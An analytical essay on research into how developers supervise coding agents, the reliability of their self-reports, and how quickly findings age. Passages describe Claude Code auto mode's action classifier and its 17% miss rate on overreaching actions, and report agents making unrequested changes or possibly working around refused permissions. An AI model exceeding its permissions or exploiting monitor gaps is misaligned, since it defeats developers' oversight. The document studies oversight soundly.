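The interview guide that Dhanorkar and colleagues published includes questions about the risks of automation that a developer considers before the agent runs and while it is running. All 17 participants acknowledged a need to constrain agents. They may well have believed it, but a developer who had never thought about the matter would have found that awkward to admit after being asked about risks. The participants' practices varied a great deal. P13, for example, said he used the default agent mode and had not "messed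 around with the configurations too much".

The guide also asks developers how they govern agents at run time and what types of interventions they make. Although these questions gave participants a chance to describe close monitoring, most said they never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. This finding therefore deserves more confidence than the unanimous one about constraints. The researchers say that asking about the time before, during and after a run shaped their four forms of oversight, but this does not explain the scarcity of monitoring as easily.

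Huang and colleagues' survey shows a similar effect. They first asked respondents for three important things they cared about when developing software, then which of these they had cared about most when using agents. In answer to the second question, 67 of the 99 mentioned a quality of the software, such as correctness or readability. The researchers acknowledge that the first question may have been leading, but explain that without it everybody might have answered "producing the right code". In the observation sessions, they did not ask specifically about software quality, and six of the 13 developers brought it up or had written it into their standing instructions to the agent. The two samples are too small and too different to compare properly, but fewer than 67 of the survey respondents would probably have thought of quality unprompted.

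Leaving a question out distorts counts in the other direction. The survey did not ask whether respondents wanted control over design, but 50 of them mentioned taking charge of it. The other 49 did not say that they leave design to the agent, so 50 is a minimum for the number who take charge of it.

Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's five stages before having them draw their own diagrams. They emphasised that nobody had to follow the stages, but they acknowledge that the framework may have anchored how participants divided up their work. Some of the participants' language suggests that it did. P3 explained that for him "the planning itself was the teaching", and "teach" is Sheridan's term for giving instructions to a machine, not a word most programmers would use for writing a prompt. At the end of the exercise, the researchers also asked participants to consider how their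 diagrams might extend to other developers and to revise them accordingly, which encourages people to remove whatever is peculiar to them. If all 19 participants start from the same five stages and finish by making their diagrams more general, the diagrams will look alike sooner, and the study will seem to reach saturation earlier than it otherwise would.

The stages that were not in Sheridan's framework are the most likely to reflect the developers' own experience. Participants drew a stage for doing something else while the machine works, although nothing in the framework suggested it, and explicitly distinguished it from monitoring. They also separated reviewing finished work from monitoring, whereas Sheridan had combined the two.

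### What "control" covers

Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that experienced developers "plan before implementing and validate all agentic outputs", but their observations are more mixed. Nine developers reviewed every change. Three on unfamiliar tasks (P1, P4 and P5) checked how the program behaved but did not necessarily review the code, and one (P12) wrote his own code. Huang and colleagues are more accurate in the conclusion, where they acknowledge that developers "may not always read agent-generated code".

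The summary can be defended if "validate" means any kind of check, since all 12 developers who used agent-written code checked it in some way. If it means reviewing every change, nine of the 12 did so, and it is unclear how many of those nine read every line. The study's table of sample verification strategies lists testing in the program's interface for P3, testing in the terminal for P11, and automated tests and a linter (a tool that scans code for common faults) for P13. These are only samples, and all three developers may also have read the code. The study therefore supports the claim that developers read what agents write only if "reviewed" means that they read the code.

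"Control" is an even broader term. The researchers use it for designing a feature oneself, writing detailed prompts and giving the agent a small piece of work at a time. Participants had the agent carry out an average of 2.1 steps per prompt, and the two whose plans ran to about 70 steps never gave it more than five or six at once. P1 and P4 exercised control by refusing software packages that the agent wanted to install, P5 by tracing a fault with a debugger after the agent had failed, and P12 by writing the code himself. When the term covers both a developer who inspects every change and one who runs the program to see if it works, it is hard to imagine what would count as not being in control.

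The difference matters because the checks catch different mistakes. Someone watching the program will notice a button that does nothing, but probably not a password stored in plain text. P1, P4 and P5 met one half of the definition of vibe coding, since they did not necessarily review the code, but not the other half, since they did not trust the agent. "Professional developers do not vibe code" is true of them only if distrusting the agent is enough to mean that someone is not vibe coding.

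The connection with unfamiliar tasks is a better finding than the slogan. If familiarity made no difference, the three developers who did not necessarily review the code could have been any three of the 12 who used it. There are 220 ways to choose three people from 12, and only one gives the three on unfamiliar tasks, so the probability is 1 in 220. However, the researchers' text lists P9, who did review everything, among those working outside their field, while their table marks P9's task as familiar. Counting it as unfamiliar raises the probability to 4 in 220. The pattern also emerged after the fact, and some striking pattern was likely among 13 people who differ in experience, tools and type of project. The contrast is still strong enough to be worth testing on a new sample.

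### Concepts, mechanisms and counterexamples

Qualitative researchers can fairly reply that much of this criticism misses the purpose of their work, which is to find useful concepts and learn why people act as they do, not to estimate percentages. Third Bit recommends qualitative methods when researchers do not yet know what to measure, and holds that twenty rich, well-analysed interviews are more informative than a hundred superficial ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues claim to have found "at least" four forms of oversight, and explicitly do not claim that their list is complete or that their findings fully generalise.

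This reply works well for concepts. The distinction between setting limits before a task and negotiating a plan with the agent is useful even if only a few developers do both, because later researchers will know to count the two separately. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, draw a related distinction between hearing all the topics and understanding them. Deeper interviews mainly help with understanding.

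One case is enough to refute a universal claim, no matter how the researchers found it. P01, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when she needs a prototype for a demonstration and does not care about the design, she is happy "letting the agent just run wild". If her account is accurate, at least one professional developer does something very close to vibe coding, and the claim that professionals never do it is false. A defensible claim would be narrower, perhaps that professionals avoid vibe coding on production software.

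Claims about mechanisms are less secure, because an interview can suggest a mechanism without showing that it is the right one. Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that their participants hardly ever monitored agents in real time because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so it was easier to wait for the result. This is plausible, and it implies that developers whose agents run for longer should watch them more. But P16, a participant in the same study, had agents that ran for 15 to 20 minutes, far longer than most, and he said he did not care what the agent did in between. Park and colleagues' participants likewise turned to other work when an agent could run for a long time unaided. These cases suggest that longer tasks alone will not make developers watch their agents. They do not refute the hypothesis, since short tasks could discourage monitoring for one reason and long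 tasks for another, such as boredom.

One of the best uses of a small sample is to look for people who should behave differently if an explanation is correct, and this needs no random selection. This method cannot support words like "most", "rarely" or "professional developers" in a summary, because those are claims about frequency and need the same kind of evidence as a count. It also depends on accurate descriptions of what people do, and P16's habits come entirely from his own account.

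## What developers report compared with what was measured

P16 may work exactly as he says. Readers who doubt him often point to METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. The tools they used are long out of date, so the 19% is now mostly of historical interest. The misjudgement is still worth studying, partly because METR knows of no other study that compares survey answers with field-experiment results for the same people and the same quantity.

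### An error about time

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI. A developer who thinks AI saved her 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, since 119 is 80% of 149. Her mistake is overestimating how long the task would have taken without AI. METR largely relied on developers for the actual times, which they reported when they finished each task.

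The trial is a good reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much difference a tool makes, but a much weaker reason to distrust their accounts of what they did with it. A developer can say whether she read a change before accepting it without imagining an alternative, so there is no reason to expect an error of the same size, or even in the same direction, as in her estimate of the tool's effect. In the trial, 75% of developers said they read every line. That figure may well be too high, but nobody can correct it by subtracting 40 percentage points.

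METR continued to use self-reports, with caution. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question, and had made them three times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

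METR warns that such answers "are not necessarily grounded in reality". It asked respondents how long they would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in a month without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

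METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but says they may have overcorrected. Either way, people's answers can depend on which studies they have read. Developers who have heard that professionals don't vibe code may also describe their own habits differently.

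### Logs and eye movements

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing what developers do with what they say. The researchers analysed two years of logs from JetBrains programming tools on 800 devices. Half belonged to people who had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and half to people who had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers about how AI had changed their work.

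The number of deletions per month grew by 102 each month among the AI users and by 7.6 among the others. Yet half of the survey respondents said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI often changes how developers work without their noticing, and attribute the gap to people's limited ability to assess themselves.

The study cannot show that any individual misreported anything, because the 62 people in the survey were not matched to the 800 devices in the logs. The survey results also look less mistaken when given as counts. Asked how often they edited code, 31 people saw no change, 27 saw an increase and four saw a decrease. Most of those who noticed a change therefore reported an increase, which matches the logs.

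A sensible developer might also not mention the logged change, because "deletions" includes every press of the backspace key. If the monthly total rises by 102 each month for two years, that comes to about 110 extra deletions per working day by the end, among people who were also typing much more. A developer could delete that much more and still truthfully say that she revises her code about as often as before. The logs end in October 2024, when most AI assistance was line completion and chat, so they do not cover supervising agents.

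*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' accounts with their behaviour. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. Some passages were labelled as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, but people had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in code quality could not explain the results.

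In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. But participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. Khojah and colleagues describe this as a gap between reviewers' intentions and their behaviour. If so, reviewers gave the supposedly AI-written code more attention than their answers suggested, while critics of self-report usually worry about the opposite.

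Those 20 people may not have been wrong, though. A reviewer can apply the same criteria and take longer to decide that the code meets them. The participants' eyes also moved in jumps of about the same length over both kinds of code, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that they read both equally thoroughly. The editor highlighted the labelled passages and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced them, which may have held people's attention whatever they believed about the code.

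The experiment also left out one of the most important shortcuts, relying on tests. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the code. Khojah's team supplied no tests because they wanted to focus on how people read code. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rely on passing tests, and in this experiment they would have had to read the code instead.

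Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers combined a survey and interviews with transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The engineers described handing over more work than before, and in the transcripts, the number of actions the agent took in a row without human input roughly doubled between February and August 2025. This supports the engineers' general impression that they were delegating more, but checking one engineer's account of her own sessions would require linking her interview to her transcripts.

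### Careful with code, less careful with commands

*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 202 respondents both how they check an agent's code and how they handle its requests for permission to act. Of these, 105 said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, but 64 of those 105 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among respondents who review code less carefully, 67% said the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

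The survey asked about seven types of action, so respondents had seven ways to count as often approving "at least one" without close review. The share of all respondents who often did so for any single type was much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected tools. The researchers also note that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. The null result is imprecise, since the odds that careful code reviewers often approve something without close review could be less than half those of other developers, or somewhat higher.

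Both answers are self-reports, so the study cannot show that people misdescribe what they do, but it does show how easily a true answer can mislead. For example, a developer asked whether she checks her agent's work might honestly say yes, thinking of the code, while a reader assumes she also meant shell commands and file access.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied permission requests in more detail. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of the 107, 51 said they read requests carefully, 36 skim them and 22 approve by default. Thirty-six said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it relies on self-reports.

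Salerno and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether people who say they read requests carefully actually do. If 93% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every word will approve 93% of them, and so will a user who rejects 7% at random. A better test would include some requests that ought to be refused and check whether users refuse them.

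In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, Ting Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have been doing. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet they explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. This is better evidence than anything in the interviews that people supervise differently from how they plan to. However, participants had none of their own files at risk, so they may have approved actions more freely than they would at work.

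### Why honest accounts go wrong

Memory is the simplest source of error. One of Salerno's interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Even at a tenth of that rate, a developer would make 36 decisions an hour, and nobody will remember them individually a week later. People remember the exceptions, such as the agent that asked another interviewee for permission to delete the C drive, so when asked what they usually do, they have to reconstruct it from a few striking cases and a general sense of how they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked respondents to think only about the past month, or their most recent typical month, which reduces the problem but still leaves a very large number of clicks to recall.

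People also want to look responsible. A developer who says she approves permission requests unread may sound negligent, particularly to a researcher from her own company, so we expect developers to overstate their care in interviews. But where managers reward heavy use of agents, developers may instead exaggerate how little they check, to seem bold in delegating.

Anonymity should reduce this pressure, but it does not guarantee more modest answers. In Salerno and colleagues' anonymous survey, 84 of 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees admitted that they understood only partly or not at all. A researcher could ask the interviewees what they meant, whereas the survey respondents only had to tick a box. Since 72 of the 115 respondents also doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, at least 41 of those 84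 must have expressed both full understanding and doubt. The two samples differ in other ways, but follow-up questions may do more than anonymity to encourage honest answers.

Words like "review", "careful" and "attention" are also vague. In the same survey, 75 of the 107 people said they pay close attention to permissions, while 51 said they read permission requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said the first but not the second. They may look only at the file name, or care a lot about their settings but very little about individual prompts. If a survey included only one of these questions, the share of practitioners counted as attentive would be 70% with the first and 48% with the second.

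In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. 105 said they carefully review most or all of that code, so at least 42 respondents must have said both. The two answers may be consistent, because many of these respondents probably don't read every line in what they call careful review. Many readers of the study would assume that they do.

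People can be sure of how they rate themselves without being able to say what the rating means. In *Do feelings matter?* (2014), eight participants rated their own productivity at intervals during 90 minutes of programming. None asked how to rate it, and all had a clear idea of their scores. Afterwards, none could explain how they had defined productivity, though six suggested that they had judged themselves against what they had expected to finish.

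People may also describe a rule when asked about a habit. P17 told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he reads and approves every line. He might naturally say this whether it precisely describes his week or is a policy he follows except when he is tired or the change is dull. Deadlines can also override such a policy. "I'm not going to read anything," one of Salerno's interviewees said about work due in three hours.

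*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 63% of its respondents require approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Someone in both groups could truthfully tell an interviewer that the agent has to ask before it does anything dangerous. METR suggests asking managers about the value that AI adds, because they may give more grounded answers than the people they manage. Managers' answers about oversight would probably be less reliable, since they are likely to know the approval rule but unlikely to see how carefully developers review each action.

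These errors don't all bias reports in the same direction, so there is no standard correction. Developers who want to look responsible usually overstate how careful they are, while a vague word can make them seem more or less careful than they are, depending on how the reader interprets it. They also remember unusual events best, which might mean the one time they caught a serious mistake or the one time they missed one.

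### Where reports and measurements agree

Self-reports of work carry information. Researchers were comparing them with automatic measurements well before coding agents existed. *Mind the Gap* (2020), for example, did so for 81 developers at Microsoft. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe another such study, in which Ziegler and colleagues linked logs from a code completion tool to users' own assessments. The share of suggestions that users accepted predicted how productive they felt better than coarse measures of output did. Users' sense of productivity was therefore related to something the tool could record, though this leaves open whether they were in fact more productive.

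How well people's ratings track their output varies widely from person to person. *Objective and self‐report work performance measures*, a study from outside software, had 142 workers who processed bills rate their own speed each day, then correlated each worker's ratings with the number of bills they processed per hour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings followed output perfectly, 0 that they were unrelated to it, and a negative value that the worker tended to report being faster on slower days. The average was 0.28, but individual workers ranged from −0.20 to 0.75.

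Age, health and years on the job did not predict who would report accurately. If the same is true of developers, a reader of an interview study cannot assume that the most experienced participants give the most reliable accounts. A study of 17 people will probably include some who report very accurately and some who report poorly, and their transcripts may look equally convincing.

Developers cannot directly observe their own speed, so it is harder for them to judge than many of the things interviewers ask about oversight, such as whether they have ever written a deny list. I expect reports of such plain facts to match the record much more closely than ratings do, but none of these studies tests this directly.

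### Which interview questions to trust

Interviews usually mix questions that people can answer well with questions that hardly anyone can answer well. The ranking below is a judgement based on the errors described above, and no study has tested the order as a whole.

| Rank | What the question asks for | Example | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something the developer can show | "Could you open your permission settings?" | The answer is on the screen, so memory and wording hardly matter |
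| 2 | A recent lapse | "When did you last accept a change you hadn't read?" | It is specific, and most people gain nothing by inventing one |
| 3 | The most recent occasion | "What did you do with the last change the agent made?" | It is specific and fresh, but easy to improve in the telling |
| 4 | A striking event | "Has an agent ever done something you had refused?" | People remember such events but may misunderstand them |
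| 5 | A reason | "Why did you skip the tests that time?" | The developer knows the circumstances but may have found the reason afterwards |
| 6 | A usual practice | "Do you review what the agent writes?" | It invites a rule, and "review" is vague |
| 7 | A frequency | "What share of permission requests do you read?" | Nobody counts |
| 8 | Something that did not happen | "How long would this have taken without AI?" | The developer has to imagine the answer |

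An interviewee's account of a lapse is more credible than an account of an ordinary recent occasion, because people want to look responsible and are reluctant to admit lapses. An interviewee who admits to reading none of the agent's output when a deadline is three hours away is more believable on that point than one who claims to read everything. The exception is a workplace where people boast about how much they delegate.

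Striking events rank fourth because people can remember them clearly and still misinterpret them. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it carry on without asking and felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may instead find another permitted way to finish the task, and the interviewee could not tell which had happened. The account is therefore good evidence that the agent kept working, but weaker evidence that it did something it was not permitted to do.

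Reasons come only fifth, which is awkward because the main purpose of these studies is to learn people's reasons. Reasons deserve more trust when they concern one occasion that the developer has just described in detail. For example, a researcher can compare "I skipped the tests because I had only changed a label" with the change itself, but "I skip tests when the risk is low" is another general rule, and the researcher has to guess what the developer counts as low.

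Much of what interview studies report about oversight belongs in the sixth row of the table, including P17's claim to approve every line and P16's claim to ignore everything between the plan and the result. An interviewer can often get evidence that belongs in a higher row by asking to see the last example. If P17 opened his most recent session and explained what he had checked in each file, he would still be giving a self-report, but a much better one.

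Questions about whether oversight works tend to fall in the last row. To answer "Would you have caught that bug if you had read the code?", a developer has to imagine a review that never took place, just as METR's participants had to imagine doing a task without AI. The 2025 trial is a direct reason to distrust answers to such questions, although it doesn't show how large the error will be or whether developers will overestimate what they would catch by reading the code.

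## How quickly the findings go out of date

Even an accurate account of how someone supervises an agent describes their work with the agent they had at the time. To judge how old a finding is, a reader needs to know when the researchers collected the data and which models participants used. The publication date can mislead. Dhanorkar and colleagues published in June 2026, six months after Huang and colleagues, whose study they cite as earlier work, but Dhanorkar's team finished its interviews about two months before Huang's team finished collecting data.

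### Dating a study

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) has some of the newest data. It surveyed 171 agent users in August and September 2026 and compared their answers with what four well-known programmers had written in 2025 about their own work with agents. The table lists this survey with four of the studies already described, and its last column gives an idea of the work agents were doing at each date.

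| Study | Fieldwork | Appeared | Models participants used | Work given to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | June 2026 | Main text names none | Mostly small tasks that finished quickly |
| Huang and colleagues | August–October 2025 | December 2025 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in the observed sessions | A median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and never more than 13 at once |
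| Qiao and colleagues | March 2026 | September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Up to six linked features in an unfamiliar codebase of about 67,000 lines |
| Park and colleagues | Sessions undated; Reddit threads from 17 May–17 August 2026 | September 2026 at the earliest | Products named, not models | On Reddit, one developer described agents running for days without interruption |
| Ververs and colleagues | 4 August–15 September 2026 | Later in 2026 | Products named, not models | 66% of users would leave implementation and routine testing mainly or wholly to the agent |

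The bottom rows describe a different kind of delegation from the top ones. The last column can't replace a test of what agents can do, though, because the tasks differ and a Reddit user's boast is weaker evidence than a recorded session.

Fieldwork dates alone may not show how widely participants' tools varied. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed used Claude Sonnet 4 and five used GPT-5, with some using both. Two still used Sonnet 3.5, and one had already moved to Sonnet 4.5. Another let Cursor choose the model automatically, so readers cannot tell which one he used. P02, whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, thought another team at her company had picked the model behind her agent. Researchers who want to record model versions may therefore have to look at the participant's screen or ask an administrator.

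When a study gives no date, its details sometimes narrow down when it took place. Park and colleagues do not say when they held their 19 sessions, but P19 used Antigravity, which Google released in November 2025, and the reference list includes web pages they consulted on 11 September 2026. P19's session must have taken place between those dates, but a ten-month range is too wide to be much use.

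Qiao and colleagues give precise dates for their sessions and warn that agents and models have changed since. According to their methods section, participants worked with Sonnet 4.6, but by the time the researchers coded the prompts, they were using two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What a ten-month delay can mean

Suppose that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months. If *t* is the delay in months and *d* the doubling time, the length grows by a factor of

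2^(*t*/*d*).

Dhanorkar and colleagues' paper was published ten months after their interviews ended. With a doubling time of four months, the length of the tasks that the best agents can complete grows by a factor of about 5.7 over that period. If they could complete a half-hour task when the interviews ended, they could complete one of nearly three hours when the paper came out.

The delay keeps growing after publication. By October 2026 the same interviews were 14 months old, which gives a factor of about 11. Huang and colleagues published within two months of finishing, when the factor was only 1.4, but by October 2026 it had risen to 8. The factor also depends heavily on the doubling time. The ten-month delay gives a factor of 2.7 if the doubling time is seven months, and 10 if it is three months.

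Developers' habits need not have changed by a factor of 5.7, because people may delegate much less than a model can handle, for reasons that a better model does not remove. Developers gave different reasons for assigning agents small steps, for example. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents, S25, had needed to break tasks down a few months earlier to get good results, but found new models "surprisingly good at developing even larger tasks". If the models' limits are the main reason for the habit, it should fade quickly. P14 and P17 told Dhanorkar and colleagues that small steps confine changes to fewer files and let them test each piece separately. A more capable agent doesn't make a large change any easier for them to check, so if this is the main reason, the habit could survive several generations of models.

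The 2026 survey gives some support to both explanations. Ververs and colleagues asked who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). For 15 of the tasks, the programmers' 2025 writings were clear enough to predict whether the answer would be the human, the agent or both. Eleven predictions held, two were inconclusive, and the other two tasks had shifted from the human to both. One of these was splitting work into chunks that a person can review. Work was still split this way in 2026, but the agent now helped to split it, which the researchers attributed to agents' better planning.

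The decision that a change is ready to ship hardly shifted from people to agents. Of the users who answered, 86% would leave it mainly or wholly to a person. This would be hard to predict from the trend in agents' abilities, since however good agents become, developers may keep the final decision because they are accountable for the result.

### Auto mode and the meaning of approval

Sometimes the tool changes so much that an old question no longer refers to the same activity. Questions about approving actions are an example, because Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission requests with automated checks.

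Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company added it. Besides the 93% approval rate already mentioned, the company was concerned about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by switching off permission checks, which is usually unsafe. Auto mode is meant as a middle course.

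In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user authorised them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

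In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%, even if the 52 were typical. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it does not offer the mode as a replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

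The classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6, a later model than any that Huang and colleagues list, so the 2025 fieldwork came before auto mode in this form. The change most affects findings about how people handle a stream of requests. Salerno's team counted how many practitioners read requests, skim them or approve by default, when those practitioners faced many requests, most of them probably harmless. The results still apply to developers who approve by hand, which remains Claude Code's default, but we can learn little from them about someone in auto mode, who may see no request for hours.

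Approval rates from before and after auto mode are not comparable. In auto mode, the user usually sees a request only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked what the agent was trying to do. If the approval rate fell from 93% to 50%, users might be no more careful than before, because the requests reaching them would be far more suspicious. Qiao and colleagues count each approval and rejection of an agent's action as an event in their screen recordings. A team that reused this coding scheme with Claude Code could see approvals fall sharply because participants had turned on auto mode.

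Auto mode complicates even one of the most reliable interview questions, the request to see a developer's permission settings. When a user enters the mode, Claude Code stops applying rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for shell commands. A researcher who sees such a rule in the settings file could conclude that the agent runs commands unchecked when the classifier is checking them, so the researcher also has to ask which mode is on.

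Other findings still hold. Deny rules also apply in auto mode, so P03's deny list works as before. Findings about how developers review finished code matter more now, because auto mode allows edits inside the project on the assumption that somebody can look at them afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described skimming finished code or relying on tests.

### Findings that age quickly

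Judgements about which tasks suit agents probably go out of date fastest. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 33 responses described agents as suitable for simple tasks and one described them as unsuitable. For complex tasks, three responses described them as suitable and 16 as unsuitable, and for work with existing or legacy code, the counts were three and 17. These counts reflect how well the agents of autumn 2025 suited people's tasks. There were exceptions even then, such as P3, who said he had used agents to move a project to React, a common software library, in three days instead of about two weeks.

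The finding that agents suit simple tasks better than complex ones may hold for longer than the counts. Developers may call a task complex partly because agents struggle with it, so if agents learn to handle today's complex tasks, people will start to think of those tasks as simple. A survey in 2028 could then report the same ratio for entirely different work. To find out what had changed, the researchers would need to ask about specific tasks, such as splitting a large set of changes into smaller commits, which respondent S16's agent failed to do.

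Findings about settings also go out of date quickly, because a vendor can change the settings at any time. P13, who kept to the default agent mode, might still use the default a year later but supervise the agent quite differently because the default had changed. "Most people keep the defaults" could well remain true, but what it implies for safety depends on what the defaults are at the time.

### The cost of reading and the limits of attention

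The findings most likely to last concern the developer's own limits. P11 compared reading an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting, which takes longer than reading your own. P01 wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent quite a while working out code she had not written. Neither problem depends on the agent writing bad code, since a flawless program can take just as long to understand.

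Research from before coding agents gives some reason to expect such limits to persist. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also warned that operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill they need when they have to take over.

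The comparison with plant operators is closer for live monitoring than for reviewing changes afterwards. An operator has to notice a fault while there is still time to act, whereas a developer can read an agent's changes an hour later because they are still in the files. Some actions, such as a command that deletes a database, do have to be caught immediately. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a reason to doubt live monitoring, and it fits the accounts of developers who told Park and colleagues that they do something else while an agent runs. It is a weaker reason to doubt later review, where the difficulty is understanding the code.

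Park and colleagues started from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervising machines, and only part of it has lasted. Planning and monitoring carried over with little change. In Sheridan's last stage, the supervisor learns from experience, but in the new framework developers write what they have learned into instruction files that the agent reads next time. That may improve the agent's next attempt but leave the developer out of practice, which was Bainbridge's concern. The overlap between the two frameworks is weak evidence that Sheridan's stages still apply, because the participants saw those stages before they drew their own.

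Data from the summer of 2026 show that the human difficulties persisted. One of Ververs and colleagues' respondents has to make himself read and judge the agent's code, which "quickly gets boring, repetitive". He fears he will end up merely approving work that the machine reports as fine. In the Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found that developers had to keep an understanding of work they had not written, one of three demands that ran through several stages of supervision. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". These individual cases cannot show whether the difficulty has grown or shrunk since 2025.

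A finding can also stay true but apply to fewer developers. In Qiao and colleagues' study, P06, whose code passed most of the tests but who could not explain it, "didn't really look at any files". Some of the Reddit developers had one agent review another's work and send problems back until the reviewer found nothing more. If practices like these spread, fewer developers will spend time reading agent-written code, even though it will still be slow to read.

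Some findings have both a lasting cause and a temporary one. P11 and P14 told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review the code again after every fix, since the agent may have changed other things too. Reading code will still take effort in the future, but they have to reread everything because agents make changes nobody asked for, a problem that eight of the developers Huang and colleagues observed also reported. An agent that reliably changed only the faulty line would remove most of that rereading.

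### Using an old study as a baseline

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe their insights as "a crucial baseline" for understanding how developers oversee agents. This is a fair defence of an ageing study, because nobody can go back and interview developers in the summer of 2025, and developers asked now how they worked then will probably describe it in light of what they do today. But researchers can use the baseline to measure change only if someone repeats the study in a way that allows comparison.

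Ververs and colleagues' study is the closest to a repeat among these studies, but its two sets of evidence are hard to compare. The 2025 evidence comes from four prominent programmers describing what they did, mostly in blog posts, while the 2026 evidence comes from 171 people saying who *should* do each task. The comparison is also coarse. A task counted as human if its average answer was clearly below 2.5 on the five-point scale, so it could move from 1.0 to 2.1 and still count as unchanged. The researchers believe that agents have become more involved even in tasks that remain mainly human. They may be right, but the four programmers' accounts provide no earlier average to check this against. The researchers present the study as exploratory and do not claim that its findings generalise statistically.

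A proper repeat would begin with the same questions, but auto mode shows that the same words can refer to different activities a year apart. Researchers can keep the old wording for comparison and add questions about what happens, as well as which feature people use. For example, "What would stop your agent from deleting a file you need?" makes sense whether the answer is a permission prompt, a classifier or nothing.

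Repeat surveys also need to recruit participants in the same way, because differences between people can look like change over time. Ververs and colleagues put the same questions to agent users and to 69 developers who did not count as agent users. The non-users averaged 2.35 on splitting work into reviewable chunks, and the users averaged 3.21. A survey with equal numbers of each group would average 2.78. If a repeat reached only users, the average would rise by 0.43 even if no one had changed their mind.

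"The same recruitment" could mean repeating the same procedure or finding the same kind of person. Running Huang and colleagues' GitHub search again a year later would repeat the procedure, but might reach many people who took up agents only once they were mainstream. Researchers would have to choose one approach and report which they had used.

Overlapping participants make change much easier to detect. Suppose half of developers follow some practice, and researchers interview 17 people in each of two years. If *p* is the share who follow the practice, *n* the number interviewed each time and *ρ* the correlation between a person's first and second answers, the 95% margin of error for the change is roughly

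1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

With 17 different people each time, the correlation *ρ* is zero and the margin of error is 34 percentage points. With the same 17 people and a correlation of 0.7, the margin falls to 18 points. That is still large, but returning to the same people would also let the researchers ask those who had changed why they did.

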